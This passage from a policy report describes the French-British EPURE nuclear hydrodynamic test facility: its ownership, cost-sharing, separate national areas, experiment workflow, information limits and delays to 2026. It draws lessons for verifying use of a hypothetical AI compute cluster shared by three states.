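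In a warhead, conventional explosives compress the nuclear material before any nuclear explosion begins. An experiment at EPURE studies this first stage inside a sealed vessel. The compressed material behaves like a fluid, so physicists call the experiment hydrodynamic. CEA's *10 Years of Cooperation Between France and the UK*, a joint brochure from November 2020, describes a machine on one side of the vessel that fires a flash of X-rays lasting 60 billionths of a second. A detector on the other side records an image of the moving material, which scientists can compare with the simulation. Some experiments use plutonium, but far less than a nuclear explosion would need, according to CEA's *The Trials on the EPURE facility*.

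### Who owns and pays for what

EPURE is a joint facility, but France alone owns it. Britain has "guaranteed and unhindered access" for 50 years. The British defence secretary owns the centre at Aldermaston, and France has the same right of access there. Each country therefore hosts something the other needs, as the Urenco partners did.

France paid for the first phase of EPURE, which included the first X-ray machine and a French assembly hall. Britain paid for the centre at Aldermaston. Since January 2015, the treaty has required the two countries to split the costs of the joint programme equally, apart from work that serves only one country's programme.

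The treaty also makes leaving slow and expensive. Once both governments have approved the second phase, a partner normally has to give ten years' notice, or one year if a later treaty conflicts with this one. If France withdraws from EPURE within the first 25 years, Britain can recover all the capital it invested there. If Britain leaves, France keeps full use of EPURE, and Britain still owes part of the cost of dismantling it.

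A similar clause could help deter Arden from breaking the rules. As host, Arden would keep the chips even if it broke them, but an enforceable duty to repay its partners would give it something to lose.

### Separate rooms and a shared machine

EPURE has a French area, a British area and joint areas. Only British staff work in the British area, and Britain's security authority must approve any visitor in advance. France applies the same rules to its own area. The restricted rooms include the assembly halls, some offices and the places where each country records sensitive data.

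The CEA brochure describes the stages of an experiment. For a British one, they are:

1. Staff check the containment vessel in a hall where both national teams work on their own equipment.
2. British staff take the vessel into their own area and assemble the experimental device inside it.
3. Meanwhile, a joint crew spends several weeks preparing the X-ray machine.
4. The vessel goes to the firing point, where connecting and aligning everything takes several more weeks.
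5. The joint crew operates the machine, and the British team records the data with its own equipment.
6. The British team backs up the data and sends them to the manager of the experiment.

This works because the X-rays pass through the vessel and form an image on equipment that only one country controls, so the crew can operate the machine without seeing the image.

The treaty gives each country the right to conduct the experiments its national programme needs at EPURE, within the facility's capacity, and a mixed team draws up the schedule. It has no formula like EuroHPC's, which divides computing time according to what each partner paid. Each experiment takes weeks of preparation, so there can't be many. French teams carried out more than ten in the first six years, or roughly two a year. The treaty has no rule for who goes first if both countries want the machine in the same month, though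 the partners may have one in their unpublished arrangements.

### What each partner can find out

The treaty and the CEA's brochure partly explain what France can learn from a British experiment. Other details have to be inferred from how the two countries divide the work.

| Information about a British experiment | Can France learn it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it meets the safety rules | Yes, through an assurance from Britain's regulator | Treaty |
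| When it took place and how long it occupied the machine | Almost certainly | Inferred from the joint crew and joint scheduling |
| How the crew set up the X-ray machine | At least in part | Inferred from the joint crew's role |
| Whether it used plutonium | Probably | Inferred from the joint radiation protection team |
| The design of the device | No | CEA brochure; the treaty allows separate, secure work |
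| The images and results | No | CEA brochure; the treaty allows separate, secure work |

The treaty allows Britain to carry out its experiments "without scrutiny from the French Republic", as long as they stay within the facility's capacity and Britain's own nuclear safety regulator confirms they follow the safety rules. France has the same freedom from British scrutiny. French and British regulators also carry out joint safety inspections.

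The CEA, the French operator, is legally responsible for all of EPURE, including rooms its staff may not freely enter. Its facility manager can inspect the British rooms for safety and security, but only with British agreement and accompanied by the senior British manager. If an accident causes nuclear damage, the CEA is liable to the victims and can then claim against Britain if British staff were at fault.

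If the cluster used this arrangement, a Breland ministry would certify Breland's March run and Arden would accept the certificate. The ministry would know what ran, and Arden would learn no secrets. But Arden distrusts Breland's government, so a certificate from one of its ministries would do little to reassure Arden.

Because the crew is joint, neither country could easily run an undeclared experiment on the X-ray machine without the other noticing. This is a side effect of sharing the work, and the treaty does not present it as a check. Work that stays inside the national rooms is much less visible to the other country.

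### Secrets, materials and disputes

Under the treaty, the partners do share some classified information on the safety and security of nuclear weapons, on certifying their stockpiles and on countering nuclear terrorism. A 2008 agreement between the two governments protects this information, and the recipient may use it only for the purpose for which it was provided. Anyone who holds intellectual property rights in the information, including a third party, must give written permission before anyone releases or uses it.

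The treaty also leaves each country's other nuclear agreements unchanged. Under a 1958 agreement, Britain exchanges nuclear technology and information with the United States, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025). British designs may therefore contain American secrets that Britain is not free to show France. The treaty doesn't mention this, but it would be another reason for separate rooms. Co-owners of an AI cluster could face the same problem if one had licensed its training code from a company or another government.

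British components travel by air between military airbases, and Britain's liability for transport ends when French representatives take them over at the French airbase. The published text doesn't explain how the parts stay secret on the road to Valduc. Waste belongs to the country whose experiment produced it, so British waste normally goes back to Britain after processing and packaging. No clause specifically covers taking results home, but the right to do so seems to follow from each country's freedom to keep its work to itself. The brochure's account of how the teams handle data fits this reading.

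If the governments disagree about the treaty, they have to consult each other. If that fails, they may refer the dispute to a settlement mechanism, but they would first have to agree on one, so neither can force the other into arbitration or court. Britain and France therefore rely more heavily on goodwill and on what each would lose by leaving than EuroHPC's partners, who can go to the EU's Court of Justice.

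### Allies who already have the weapons

Both countries had nuclear weapons long before they built EPURE. A successful British experiment doesn't threaten France, and may even benefit it, because the treaty's preamble treats any threat to one country's vital interests as a threat to the other's. Joulaud attributes the agreement to trust between partners who know each other and see the world in similar ways. The 2025 Northwood Declaration on nuclear cooperation went further, stating that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries (Allison, 2026, *Britain deepens nuclear ties with France and Australia*).

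The treaty therefore mainly addresses the last of the co-owners' four questions, whether each side's secrets stay safe. It doesn't entitle France to know what Britain tested, which warhead the results will help improve, or what else British staff did in their rooms. The preamble reaffirms both countries' commitments under the test ban, but the published text gives neither a way to verify that the other's experiments comply.

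Arden, Breland and Corvia could copy the separate rooms by giving each owner a locked section with a third of the chips. This would protect each owner's secrets from the others quite well if each could guard its own section. But each would have 2.4 million chip-hours a month that its partners could not observe. At realistic speeds, that is enough for about eleven training runs the size of GPT-3's.

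A closer copy would share the chips and have a joint crew run them. Breland could then see when and for how long Arden used them, without relying only on records kept by Arden's staff. This is probably the most useful part of the example for a shared cluster. However, the X-ray machine works from outside the vessel, whereas an AI chip has to process the secret data and weights itself. A joint crew with full control of the chips could read the data and weights unless the job ran in a secure enclave. People can also follow two experiments a year much more closely than 1,000 jobs a month.

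### Delays and changes up to 2026

The first experiment at EPURE took place on schedule, but the British buildings and the other X-ray machines came after the dates set in the treaty.

| Part of EPURE | Date in the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First X-ray machine and French assembly hall | 2014 | First experiment in October 2014 |
| British assembly buildings | 2016 | In service in 2019 |
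| Second X-ray machine | 2019 | In use since 2023 |
| Third X-ray machine | 2022 | First X-rays in November 2024 |

The machines also started in a different order than planned. According to CEA's *The UK/French joint technological developments*, the second was to be Merlin, built at Aldermaston, and the third a French machine similar to the first. But the two machines described in *Performances of a dual-axis radiographic diagnostic for hydrotest* (2025) are both of the French type, so the second French machine evidently started before Merlin. The Ministry of Defence reports that the British-supplied machine fired its first X-rays at EPURE in November 2024, which doesn't necessarily mean it was ready for experiments. The treaty also provided for a second firing point by 2022, but the 2020 brochure describes only one.

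EPURE has since become more important to Britain, which is developing Astraea, the first British warhead designed since the country stopped testing underground. The Ministry of Defence expects EPURE to play an important role in the work.

Little is public about how the partners use the site. The treaty leaves the detailed financial, security and operating rules to separate arrangements that are "appropriately classified". The brochure gives a rough count of French experiments up to 2020 but no breakdown of machine time. In February 2026, a defence minister told Parliament in a written answer that the government decides case by case what to release about its nuclear work with allies (Pollard, 2026, *France*).

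Members of Parliament may eventually see more than the public does. Britain's Public Accounts Committee had recommended a parliamentary committee that could examine sensitive spending. In June 2026, the government agreed to seek a new House of Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear programmes and their costs, according to the Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026).

Cooperation has also spread beyond Valduc. In January 2014, the two countries expanded the programme to include an upgrade of a British explosives research facility at Aldermaston. The Northwood Declaration of July 2025, quoted in the Ministry of Defence's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, describes their nuclear forces as "independent, but can be coordinated". The declaration also created a steering group of senior officials, which first met that December, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to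 Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration*.

In November 2026, the group agreed that each country would start using the other's own trials facilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026). The statement does not give the terms of access. EPURE's designers planned separate national areas from the start, but a facility built for one country may have no rooms from which a visiting team can exclude its host.
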